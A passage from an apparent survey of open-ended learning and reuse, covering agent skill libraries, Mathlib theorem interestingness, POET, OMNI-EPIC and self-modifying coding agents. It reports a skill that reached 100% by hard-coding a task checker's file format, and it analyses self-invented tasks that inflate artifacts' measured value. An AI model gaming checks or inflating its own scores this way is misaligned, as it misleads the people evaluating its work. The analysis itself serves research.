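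*SkillRL* (2026) added a library of skills while training agents by reinforcement learning on household and shopping tasks. Replacing the skills with raw records of earlier attempts reduced performance by up to 25%. This suggests that extracting general lessons from attempts is more useful than saving full records of them. But only 12 of the 55 skills in the starting library were general, and the rest were for particular kinds of task.

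What an agent discards also seems to matter. *HyperSkill* (2026) describes a system that removes skills of little use and merges duplicates, and reports gains of 4.9 to 11.2 points over an agent with no memory on three benchmarks with one model. In the same study, an agent with a library like Voyager's scored 7 points below one with no memory on one benchmark with GPT-4o. Good results in Minecraft therefore support using a skill library there, but don't show that the same method works everywhere.

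Some systems test each skill by its effect, which is close to calculating V(a). *SkillGen* (2026) records an agent's performance without a skill, then runs the same tasks with each candidate. *SkillMaster* (2026) compares results before and after each change to a skill. In one case, an agent's skill for heating food began with putting the food in the microwave, but in its simulated world heating worked only while the agent held the food. Correcting the skill removed six unnecessary steps from another heating task. These tests would reject a duplicate or harmful skill, but they measure breadth only if the test tasks are varied. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), for example, one skill that brought accuracy to 100% included the exact file format required by the task's checking program, which may be useless for other tasks.

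### Which systems meet which standard?

All the systems in this table store artifacts, but few of them clearly meet the other three standards:

| System | Retrieved | Used on later tasks | Responsible for better results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager | Yes | Probably, but calls not counted | Yes in a new Minecraft world, with few runs |
| LEGO-Prover | About 6% of lemmas | Almost never | No, at equal cost |
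| TroVE | Yes | 3 times in 3,201 questions | No |
| Office agents with a tool folder | Yes | 42 of 75 tools | No detectable gain |
| Web agents with a library | Yes | Not counted | No, at roughly equal cost |
| *MIRIX-2.0* | Yes | Probably | Probably, on held-out tasks |
| Self-improving agent in *SelfSearch* | Yes | One tool in 77% of tasks, another in 39%, the other three in under 10% | Not shown for each tool |

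None of them both counts reuse across very different tasks and shows a clear gain with the same amount of compute. The evidence that agents can make broadly useful artifacts is therefore weaker than one might assume from the number of stored skills.

The reuse definition helps explain why a skill can look general and still be worth very little. For a language model, the library L effectively includes everything it learned in training. A function that tests whether a number is prime applies to many problems, but a model that can already write one saves almost nothing by storing it. As models improve, more of what they store duplicates what they can already do.

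Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Skills written by people added 28.8 points in natural science, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have probably seen more of the relevant methods in training. An agent's library may therefore be most useful for things its model couldn't easily have learned beforehand, such as the habits of a particular laboratory or the layout of an unfamiliar building.

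## Do mathematicians find the most reused results the most interesting?

Mathematicians mostly don't find the most reused theorems the most interesting. How much later proofs use a theorem is a poor guide to whether mathematicians single it out, and it barely improves on a prediction made from what they could see when the theorem was first proved. But for definitions, later use is a better predictor of which ones mathematicians single out than anything visible beforehand.

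Mathematics allows a fairly direct test because formal libraries record reuse. A formal library is a collection of definitions and theorems written in a language that a computer can check, and each proof refers to the earlier results it depends on. In Mathlib, the main library for the language Lean, anyone can therefore look up how often later work has used each definition or theorem.

### Three signs of interest

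*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studies 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib. Gangloff looked for theorems that mathematicians had already singled out in one of three ways, rather than asking them for ratings. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as main results in the notes at the top of a file. Curators had put some theorems on lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems and one of undergraduate topics. And 1,684 theorems had a comment that called them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The two groups that overlap most share only about a tenth of their combined theorems.

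Gangloff then measured features of each theorem. Some are known as soon as someone proves it, such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the height of the chain of earlier results underneath. Another is the range of subfields the proof draws on,

H = −Σₖ pₖ × log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the results it uses that come from subfield k. If they all come from algebra, H is 0. If half come from algebra and half from topology, it is 1, and an equal split among four subfields gives 2.

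Other features describe later use. They include the number of later results that use the theorem, the number of subfields those results come from, and the length the library saves by stating the theorem once. If u proofs use it, the saving is

(u − 1) × length of its proof − length of its statement

This is nearly the same arithmetic as for a piece of code in DreamCoder's library.

A statistical model combined the features into a score, learning the weights from some files and predicting which theorems were marked in others. The score's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen marked theorem above a randomly chosen unmarked one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

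| Score based on | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Range of subfields the proof draws on | 0.636 | 0.651 | 0.657 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features known when the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All those features and later use | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

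Ranking results by how much they were later used puts the main result higher in 58 pairs out of 100, only eight more than guessing would. Adding later use to the features known at the time of the proof changes the AUROC by at most 0.003, which could easily be chance.

The features known beforehand do much better, but they are far from fully explaining which theorems are marked. With an AUROC of 0.783, about 22% of the unmarked theorems in a subfield still score higher than a marked one, on average. Mathlib has about 73 unmarked theorems for every marked one, so a list of the highest scores would include many theorems that nobody marked.

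Gangloff also used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, with the theorem's name hidden. Given both statement and proof, the model did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems and somewhat better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned which results people teach and survey, which can't be measured from the theorem itself. Combining the ratings with the features worked better than either alone. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might need the features less.

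### How much do mathematicians agree?

The people who write file notes, keep lists and name theorems could have quite different ideas of what matters. To find out, Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three groups, plus a small adjustment for each. On main results, the shared weights alone had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 after the adjustment. The share of the signal they kept was therefore

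(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

For curated lists and named theorems, the shares were 99% and 98%.

These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the shared weights were learned from all three groups. Weights learned only from named theorems predicted main results with an AUROC of 0.706, which keeps about 73% of the signal by the same formula. So the groups mostly agree, but each also reflects preferences of its own.

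Under the shared weights, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long relative to its statement and rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields. It also scores higher if it differs from earlier theorems and states its assumptions explicitly. Gangloff trusts only the direction of each weight, because some features rise and fall together and the model can't separate their effects.

Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted its main results slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists value similar things. Individual mathematicians do differ in taste. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each author's papers in half, and compared which results they had chosen to state in their introductions. Preferences in the two halves of an author's papers were four to six times as similar as those in two random sets of papers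 from the same field, though these personal differences were small compared with the preferences everyone shared.

Part of the pattern also holds in Metamath and HOL Light, two formal libraries that other communities built. Mathlib's shared weights predicted which Metamath theorems were on a list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they ranked Metamath results with names that don't come from a person below ordinary theorems (0.416). Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, under which order doesn't matter in an operation like addition. People may name such a law because they need to refer to it, so a name isn't always a sign of interest.

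The breadth that matters in these results is the range of subfields a theorem draws on. A proof that combines algebra and topology is broad even if nobody ever uses the theorem again. The definition instead concerns how many different tasks the theorem helps with afterward. Gangloff's combined score for later use included the number of subfields that used a theorem, but it still predicted interest less well than the range of subfields in the theorem's own proof.

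### Being used and being valued

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ranks the items in Mathlib by how often they are used. The fact that everything is equal to itself comes second, with 69,580 uses. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a famous result about what the remainders after division reveal about a number, isn't in the top 100. Lean adds about 74% of all the references automatically, to fill in steps that a mathematician would never write down, so a count of uses measures technical convenience as much as mathematics.

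If interesting things are new things that are useful for many tasks, mathematicians should single out the theorems that help with many later proofs. Evidence from Mathlib, which records millions of uses, counts against this definition. Gangloff scored theorems by how often they are used, how widely those uses spread across subfields and how much they shorten proofs, and the score predicted very little about which theorems mathematicians single out. Because the score included breadth and proof length, a defender of the definition can't object that it only counted uses.

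A defender can still object that use in Mathlib's proofs is only one kind of usefulness. Mathlib doesn't record when a physicist applies a theorem or a teacher uses it to explain an idea. It also records which theorems a proof cites but not which ideas it borrows. Proofs rarely use Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But the attempts to prove it led to much of modern algebraic number theory. The methods developed in those attempts have many uses, and mathematicians may admire the theorem because of them.

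Gangloff's measure can also overstate how much work a theorem saves. The formula for an artifact's value compares how much work a task takes with and without the artifact. Gangloff's measure calculates the saving as if every proof that uses the theorem would otherwise have to repeat the theorem's own proof in full. But another theorem might be able to replace it with one extra line, in which case the real saving is tiny. A better test would remove a theorem from the library and find the shortest way to repair everything that depended on it.

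The signs of interest are imperfect too. A file's main results are usually what its author set out to prove, and they tend to come at the end, where little has been built on them yet. Gangloff points out that fame, priority and convenience for teaching also affect which results people name or list, and that authors may often cite a technical lemma without finding it interesting. Gangloff also describes a survey by Quaresma and Graziani in which geometry experts listed usefulness as one of six things that make a theorem interesting, along with simplicity, surprise, depth, beauty and historical or teaching value.

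These objections show that the test is incomplete, but they save the definition only if someone says beforehand which other uses count. Otherwise a defender could always find some use for a theorem that mathematicians turned out to like.

The best evidence for this definition of open-endedness comes from applying the same test to mathematical definitions. Mathlib's notes mark 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones. Later use identified these with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for features known beforehand and 0.549 for the language model. The weights that worked for theorems did barely better than chance (0.522). Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for their content.

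Mathematicians write definitions to use later, while a theorem is often the goal of the work. The results therefore fit the claim that reuse makes tools such as definitions interesting much better than they fit a claim about everything mathematicians admire. An AUROC of 0.677 is still modest, and part of it may arise because people use a definition more after the notes draw attention to it.

The value of a definition is also harder to predict. Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to use a model to predict which would be among the most used two years later. Once the model included how much people already used each definition, adding other features did not improve its predictions. A program that invents definitions may have to keep them provisionally and test what it can do with them.

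Usefulness might also help a program choose between versions of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and kept those that a computer could prove. Without clues from the surrounding text, a model using the features picked out the original in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for a random choice. This small advantage mostly disappeared on kinds of variant it hadn't trained on. Gangloff suggests comparing the variants by what each one makes it possible to prove.

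### Theorems that shorten other theorems

A theorem can rely heavily on reused results even if no one reuses the theorem itself. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compared the written length of each item in Mathlib with its length after expanding every definition and theorem it uses into basic symbols. The typical written length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols, however many layers lay underneath. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest reached about 10^104 symbols. This may help explain why the height of the chain was such a good predictor, since a high chain lets a short text express an enormous amount.

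Aksenov and colleagues suggest using this compression to measure interest, but a trivial result can easily score high. Mathlib's statement that zero is infinitesimal is 8 words and symbols long as written and about 3.6 × 10^31 when expanded. It relies on much earlier work but contributes hardly anything itself. They therefore also propose a ranking that gives a theorem credit for supporting other valuable mathematics.

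Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, focus on how useful a theorem is for proving others. They wanted a goal for a program that chooses its own conjectures, one that doesn't depend on people rating them. They propose looking for a small collection of theorems from which many other provable statements follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it makes many more statements provable in a few steps without making the collection much longer.

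Suppose a collection of theorems lets us prove 40 of 100 test statements in at most five steps each. Adding one new theorem raises this to 60, while adding a different one of the same length raises it only to 45, so the first is more useful. A clumsier version of a known theorem isn't worth adding. Joining fifty theorems with "and" doesn't help either, because the combined theorem is about as long as the fifty together. This measure is close to the cost-saving formula, with each provable statement as a task, the number of steps as the cost, and the theorem's length as the cost of keeping it.

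Bengio and Malkin also connect usefulness with surprise. A program learns little from adding a statement to the collection if it can already predict that the statement is true. A theorem that is unexpectedly true may improve the program's predictions about many other statements.

The proposal comes without experiments, and nobody can check every provable statement. Bengio and Malkin suggest that how and how often people use a theorem may be enough for an estimate. Gangloff's results give reason for caution about that estimate, at least if the aim is to match what mathematicians single out. They don't refute the proposal itself, which concerns everything that could be proved, including the many results not yet in Mathlib.

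The hardest part is deciding which statements should count. Most provable statements, such as the sum of two particular 50-digit numbers, interest no one. A collection that helped prove billions of these could rank above one that helped with a few deep questions. Weighting the statements would solve this, but somebody would have to choose the weights, as with any other task distribution. Bengio and Malkin leave practical applications for later work and note, much as Poincaré did, that many theorems pursued for their beauty turned out to be useful.

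### A program that learns what to build on

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tested a system that learns which concepts are worth developing. It works in an environment called FERMAT, where a program starts with a few definitions and builds on them using fixed rules. For example, one rule can use multiplication to define "x divides y", which means that some number times x equals y. Another rule counts how many numbers satisfy a condition, such as being a divisor of a given number. Fixing that count at two gives the prime numbers. Other rules produce conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle.

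The number of possible concepts grows very quickly, so the program needs a score to decide which ones to build on. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write small Python programs that calculate this score. Each scoring program guided several attempts to build a theory and earned a point whenever an attempt produced an item from a hidden list. For number theory, the list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. The language model then wrote new scoring programs based on the best ones so far. In the full method, EvoAbstract, the model also searched the successful programs for useful pieces of code every eight rounds and stored them in a library, much as DreamCoder does.

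For comparison, the researchers used random choices and several hand-written scores from HR, a program from around 2000. One of HR's scores, novelty, is based on how many known concepts have exactly the same examples. Another, comprehensibility, favors concepts that took few steps to build. They also asked the larger model GPT-4o for 64 scoring programs without any rounds of improvement, and ran their own method without the library, which makes it essentially an earlier algorithm called FunSearch. The table shows how many items on the list each method found in an average attempt of 60 seconds:

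| Method | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from a finite field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of HR's scores | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Best of GPT-4o's 64 programs | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

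Novelty alone did about as well as choosing at random. The system did best with the learned scores from every starting point, and from basic arithmetic it found more than twice as many items with them as with any other method. Starting from almost nothing, it rediscovered addition, multiplication and divisibility, and starting from arithmetic it reached powers and prime numbers. But the 24 items it found are only 13% of the list, and they include few of the textbook's conjectures.

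The library of code made little difference. EvoAbstract did better than FunSearch when starting from arithmetic and worse from the other two starting points, and its arithmetic results varied so much between the four runs (a standard deviation of 10.5) that its lead there means little. It usually improved faster at first and then stalled, because the language model kept reusing the stored code and stopped trying different ideas.

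This system rewards usefulness indirectly. A scoring program earns points over a whole attempt, so it does well if it favors concepts that later lead to items on the list, even when those concepts aren't on the list themselves. Stepping stones therefore get some credit without anyone having to identify them in advance. HR also had a more direct measure of reuse, called productivity, which is the share of all concepts that the program built from a given one. The published comparison gives no separate result for productivity, so it doesn't show how well reuse would have worked as a score by itself.

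Even the best learned scores sometimes overvalued a concept because it was used. They were too high for equality because it is essential early on, and the program then produced many redundant or empty statements about things being equal. A basic fact about equality is also among the most used results in Mathlib. Prime numbers had the opposite problem. Much of number theory depends on them, but the program had built so many other concepts by the time it found them that it rarely did anything valuable with them.

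The hidden list also limits which concepts the system can learn to rate highly. A concept that isn't on the list earns points only by leading to one that is, so the scores favor routes to known mathematics. A new theory with hundreds of uses would earn nothing if none of its results appeared in the textbook.

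## How would the definition change an open-ended learning system?

The biggest change would be in how the system decides what to keep. Existing open-ended systems invent tasks, learn to do them and store the results. They mostly keep what is new, what is neither too easy nor too hard, or what a language model rates as interesting. A system that followed the definition would instead test each new artifact on tasks not used to make it, and keep the artifact only if it saved more resources than it used.

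### From obstacle courses to written worlds

An open-ended learning system usually proposes a task, learns it, stores the result, and uses the stored results to propose the next task. A well-known example is POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a 2019 system in which simulated two-legged walkers learn to cross obstacle courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes the original and an improved version.

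POET starts with one easy course and one untrained walker. Once a walker does well enough, POET creates new courses by randomly changing that walker's course. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and adds the most novel of the rest. Each walker trains on its own course, but POET also regularly tests it on the others. If it beats the walker training on another course, a copy of it replaces that walker and continues training there.

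To test whether this roundabout route was necessary, the researchers picked 15 courses that Enhanced POET had created and solved, from early, middle and late in five runs. They then trained new walkers directly on each course, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. Two standard training methods, including POET's own, could solve early courses but none of the late ones. Training that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles in steps of 2% also did much worse than POET on the middle and late courses. The comparison favors POET somewhat, because it used only courses that POET had solved. But it shows that a method can fail when trained directly on a hard task, yet succeed after learning other tasks that nobody chose as preparation.

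The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it stopped finding new courses after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET could generate ground of any shape and was still adding courses when the experiments ended at 60,000 rounds, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET would eventually run out of courses a walker could physically cross.

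*OMNI-EPIC* removes that limit in principle by having a language model write each new world as a program. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) used it to train a simulated wheeled robot. The language model receives tasks the robot has learned or failed, proposes a new one, and writes the code for the world and the reward. The model then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interesting. The robot starts training from the skills it learned on the closest completed task. If the robot fails, the model can make the task easier to learn.

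In one run of OMNI-EPIC, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC made a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that the robot would succeed. None of the starting tasks had moving objects, but later ones had levers, buttons and moving platforms.

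OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or the test for interestingness. It also did better on a count of tasks that were new, learned and interesting, but a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so the measure partly rewarded OMNI-EPIC for following its own prompts. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that the variety made any one robot more capable.

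### Newer systems

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to coding agents that rewrite their own code. An agent studies its record on a programming benchmark, then proposes and makes an improvement. The system stores every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Any stored agent can become the parent of the next.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which require changes to existing Python software. The first agent solved 20%. Versions of the system that built only on the latest agent, or that used the first agent to make every change, did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

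The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, where the first agent scored 14.2%. The best agent from a separate run on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the first agent scored 20%. This is good evidence that some of the improvements were useful beyond the tasks that prompted them. But the system didn't use these results to decide which agents to store.

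Its archive and its rule for choosing parents were fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their own self-improvement procedure, and reports that they made gains in more than one domain.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, gave OMNI-EPIC's approach a fixed purpose, which was to train an agent for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. A language model writes practice levels. An early level might put tools and materials close by, and a later one might take them away. The agent always spends 20% of its training in the ordinary game. The table shows average scores in 1,024 worlds that the agent had never seen:

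| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 48.6 |
| New levels build on randomly chosen old ones | 46.4 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.8 |
| No practice levels | 41.6 |
| Language model knows nothing about the agent's progress | 41.1 |

The full system made iron armor in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative method. It also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games, which no alternative method did. When new levels built on randomly chosen ones, the average score fell only a little, but success against the gnome warrior fell to 0.6%. Choosing good stepping stones therefore seems to matter most for the hardest tasks. Mitsides and colleagues say that reliably telling useful practice levels from distracting ones is still an open problem.

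### A loop based on savings

The definition suggests a way to tell them apart, which is to measure whether practice on one level makes other levels easier. For artifacts in general, the loop would have four steps:

1. Make an artifact, such as a tool, a program or a skill, while working on some of the tasks.
2. Choose a varied sample of other tasks. Do each one with the artifact available and again without it, and record the saving.
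3. Estimate the total saving on future tasks, and subtract the cost of making, testing and keeping the artifact. Keep it if the result is positive.
4. Update the task distribution by adding tasks that have become possible and adjusting the weights to match what actually comes up. Then start again.

The second step has to count every task in the sample, including those where the system ignored the artifact, because otherwise luck can look like a benefit. The third step finds artifacts worth keeping, but these aren't necessarily interesting. To find interesting ones, the system also needs to record the effective number of tasks each artifact helps, and to favor broad artifacts when it decides what to build on next.

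Suppose a carpenter expects 30 more jobs and tries three artifacts on ten varied ones:

| Artifact | Saving on the ten test jobs | Expected saving on 30 jobs | Cost | Value | Effective number of tasks helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable jig | 1 hour on each of six | 18 hours | 5 hours | 13 hours | 6 |
| Custom bracket | 8 hours on one | 24 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours | 1 |
| Second, identical jig | None | 0 | 1 hour | −1 hour | None |

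The carpenter should keep the first jig and the bracket. The bracket has the higher estimated value, but that estimate depends on a single job. A kind of job that makes up only 2% of the work has about an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of ten. If the bracket's job is that rare, the bracket's real value is 0.02 × 8 × 30 − 4 = 0.8 hours. The jig's estimate is based on six jobs, so it is less likely to be so far off. A broad artifact's value is therefore easier to measure, which is another reason to prefer breadth.

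Existing systems have different parts of this loop:

| System | Does it try artifacts on other tasks? | What decides whether something stays? | Does it change its tasks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POET | Yes, walkers visit other courses | Novelty and difficulty of the course | Yes |
| OMNI-EPIC | Not before storing them | A language model's judgment and the robot's success | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Only the best agents, after the run | Whether the agent can still edit code | No |
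| Dreaming in Code | It tests the agent in new worlds, but not the effect of each level | How close the agent's success rate is to one-half | Yes, apart from the 20% in the ordinary game |

SkillGen and SkillMaster, which compare an agent's results with and without a skill, come closer on the second and third steps, but they don't invent an endless series of tasks.

Enhanced POET already collects most of the measurements the definition requires. To test whether a course is new, it runs every past and present walker on the course and ranks their scores. The course counts as new if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where it wastes energy, but first on a course full of stumps. The same scores show how many courses each walker can handle, so POET could also use them to measure breadth. Wang and colleagues found that the walkers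 tended to be specialists.

### Artifacts that become useful later

The test in the second step can reject the artifacts that matter most in the long run. Stanley and Lehman argue that nobody can know in advance which stepping stones lead to a distant achievement. Microwave ovens came from radar research, and computers depended on vacuum tubes, which inventors had developed for unrelated reasons. An early vacuum tube would have saved nothing on the calculations people did with an abacus, so the loop would have discarded it.

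Usefulness also depends on the surroundings. Stanley and colleagues point out that gears for climbing hills are an innovation only if there are hills and people want to climb them.

An artifact's value depends on the rest of the library, so a system can remeasure it whenever the library changes. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) studied how much such measurements change. They defined a component's usefulness as the number of products someone can make with it but not without it. In one of their datasets, the components were 381 ingredients and the products were 56,498 recipes.

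Cocoa is a better purchase than cayenne for a small kitchen, but cayenne is better for a large one. A cook with every ingredient can make 7,950 recipes that use cayenne and 4,801 that use cocoa. A cook with a random third of the ingredients can make only about 40 of the cayenne recipes but 86 of the cocoa ones. Cayenne recipes have 10.6 ingredients on average and cocoa recipes 7.2, so a small kitchen is more likely to lack something that a cayenne recipe needs.

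Fink and colleagues proved a rule that makes such reversals partly predictable. Let u(c) be the number of recipes with c ingredients that include a given ingredient and that the cook can already make. If the number of ingredients in the kitchen grows by a factor of x, the ingredient's usefulness becomes roughly

u(1) + u(2)x + u(3)x² + u(4)x³ + …

Suppose one ingredient appears in ten recipes that use two ingredients each, and another appears in four recipes that use four each. The first is more useful now. If the number of ingredients in the kitchen doubles, the first will appear in about 10 × 2 = 20 recipes and the second in about 4 × 2³ = 32.

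A far-sighted cook would use this forecast, while a short-sighted one would buy whatever adds the most recipes today. With the recipe data, the short-sighted strategy made about twice as many recipes as the far-sighted one at first, but later only about half as many. With data on software products and the tools used to build them, the short-sighted strategy was ahead by a factor of ten early on but eventually fell behind. With letters and English words, the two strategies hardly differed. How much a system should discount its current measurements therefore depends on the domain.

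Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, call the opposite case "anti-serendipity", where a component is useful now but falls behind later. They recommend the short-sighted strategy to start-ups, which need returns soon. A learning system with little computing power is in a similar position, because its first artifacts have to provide the resources for making later ones.

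These results answer only part of the objection. The forecast starts from recipes the cook can already make, so an ingredient that appears in none of them gets a forecast of zero. The list of recipes is also fixed from the beginning, whereas the first vacuum tubes had uses that nobody had thought of. The definition gives no reason to prefer one artifact to another if neither saves anything yet, so a system would need some other guide, such as novelty or learnability.

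### What keeping everything would cost

A system could avoid the problem by never discarding anything, as the Darwin Gödel Machine nearly does. But a large stock of parts can make it harder to build things. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) illustrates this with three children who each scoop the same number of Lego pieces from their own box. The first has ordinary bricks. The second has glued pieces that are often used together, such as wheels and axles, and can build the most toys. The third has also glued pieces that are only occasionally used together, and builds the fewest, because many of the assemblies belong to toys the child can't finish.

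Fink and Teimouri then checked which combinations would be worth turning into single components in real data. They counted a combination as helpful if it increased the number of things someone could make from a random selection of components. The table covers combinations of up to five parts:

| Data | Combinations | Helpful ones | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters in English words | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
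| Ingredients in recipes | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Drugs in combination therapies | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

In each case, at least 96% of the helpful combinations were complete products, such as a whole word or recipe. Turning the best pairs into components 20 times in a row multiplied the number of makeable products by between 2 and 28, but most other combinations are a hindrance.

The result probably exaggerates the problem for software. A program can keep both an assembly and its separate parts, and it can search its library instead of drawing from it at random. But a larger library still takes longer to search and contains more tools that look relevant but aren't.

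Two stores may work better. The system would search a working library of artifacts that have already saved something for every task. It would keep the rest in an archive and retest them only occasionally. Suppose the archive has 1,000 artifacts, and the system retests ten of them on 20 tasks in each round. That takes only 200 trials per round, but each artifact is retested only once every 100 rounds, so the archive's main drawback is delay.

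The system could also give an artifact credit for what others build on it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole clade is, meaning an agent and all its descendants. A mediocre agent can then rank highly because of its descendants. This rewards stepping stones the system has already used, but it can't identify one before anything builds on it.

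### Tasks that flatter the artifacts

A system that invents its own tasks can make almost any artifact look useful. With five equally weighted tasks, the ladder from the earlier example had a value of 2.4 hours and the bracket 1.6. If the system then invents 15 more tasks, each to put the same cabinet on another sloping wall, the unchanged bracket helps with 16 of the 20 tasks. Its value rises to 6.4 hours while the ladder's falls to 0.6, and the bracket's effective number of tasks rises from 1 to 16.

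This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a system that varies tasks it has mastered will produce many that suit the tools it already has. OMNI-EPIC also uses the same language model to write the task, the reward and the program that checks for success, so one error could affect all three.

Dreaming in Code has a related flaw. It scores a practice level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A level decided by a coin toss would always have that success rate, and the agent would keep returning to it without learning anything. If the score measured savings on other tasks instead, this level would score low, because practicing it wouldn't make anything else easier. But if the system also invented those other tasks, the measurement would have the weakness shown by the 15 sloping walls.

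Ranking artifacts on each task, as Enhanced POET does, offers a partial defense. The available tools rank in the same order on all 16 walls, with the bracket first, so a system that compared rankings would treat the walls as roughly one task. Comparing rankings would also give the definition a way to decide when two tasks are different, which it lacks. But the rankings depend on which artifacts the system already has, so the system could miss a difference that none of them reveals.

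Using some tasks from outside the system is a stronger defense. Dreaming in Code reserves a fifth of training for the ordinary game and measures progress in worlds that its language model didn't write. People could also supply tasks, or the system could draw them from a record of its users' requests. The system could still invent practice tasks, but savings on those wouldn't count toward an artifact's value.

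A fixed list of outside tasks limits open-endedness, because artifacts that create new tasks, as trees do, get no credit for doing so. A compromise is to count a new task only for artifacts made after it, or only once other systems or people have taken it up independently. This makes cheating harder, but it delays credit for artifacts that really create new kinds of work.

### The price of testing

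Testing 100 artifacts on 200 tasks each takes 20,000 trials, and many may need repeating because of random variation. The trials without the artifact add relatively little, because the system can reuse their results for every candidate until the library changes. Even so, testing could easily take more computing than making the artifacts. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

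That system saved effort by testing in stages. A new agent first attempted ten tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and only the strongest agents went on to another 140. Suppose 100 artifacts are tested this way, and 30 pass the first stage and five pass the second. Testing them takes 100 × 10 + 30 × 50 + 5 × 140 = 3,200 trials, about a sixth of the 20,000 needed to test every artifact on all 200 tasks.

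Short tests favor artifacts that help with many tasks. An artifact that helps with only 2% of tasks has about an 82% chance of helping with none of the first ten. This bias is often acceptable when a system is looking for broadly useful artifacts, but it would be a serious mistake to judge something like a fire extinguisher this way, so rare but important tasks need a separate test.

A system could also test a new tool during real work by leaving it out of one job in ten, chosen at random, and comparing the results. If the tool saves an average of an hour per job, this adds about ten hours of work over 100 jobs, but it requires no extra jobs. The method works best when mistakes are easy to undo.

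The objection is strongest when useful artifacts are very rare. FunSearch, the program-writing system used for comparison in the mathematics experiments, needed about a million attempts to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. Nobody could test a million candidates thoroughly, so a system would first need to estimate quickly which ones were promising. Any bias in that estimate would affect everything the system kept.

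### Useful for harmful tasks too

An artifact that helps with many tasks will usually help with some harmful ones. A better tool for finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. The more general a tool is, the harder it is to prevent one use without losing the others, so a system that looks for widely useful artifacts will tend to find ones that are difficult to control.

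Giving harmful tasks negative weights would only partly help. Suppose an artifact saves an hour on each of 99 harmless tasks and on one harmful task. If each harmless task has a weight of 1 and the harmful one has a weight of −100, the artifact's value is 99 − 100 = −1, and the system rejects it. But someone has to list the harmful tasks, decide how bad each one is, and find a safe way to test for them. Large enough penalties would also make the system reject nearly every general tool.

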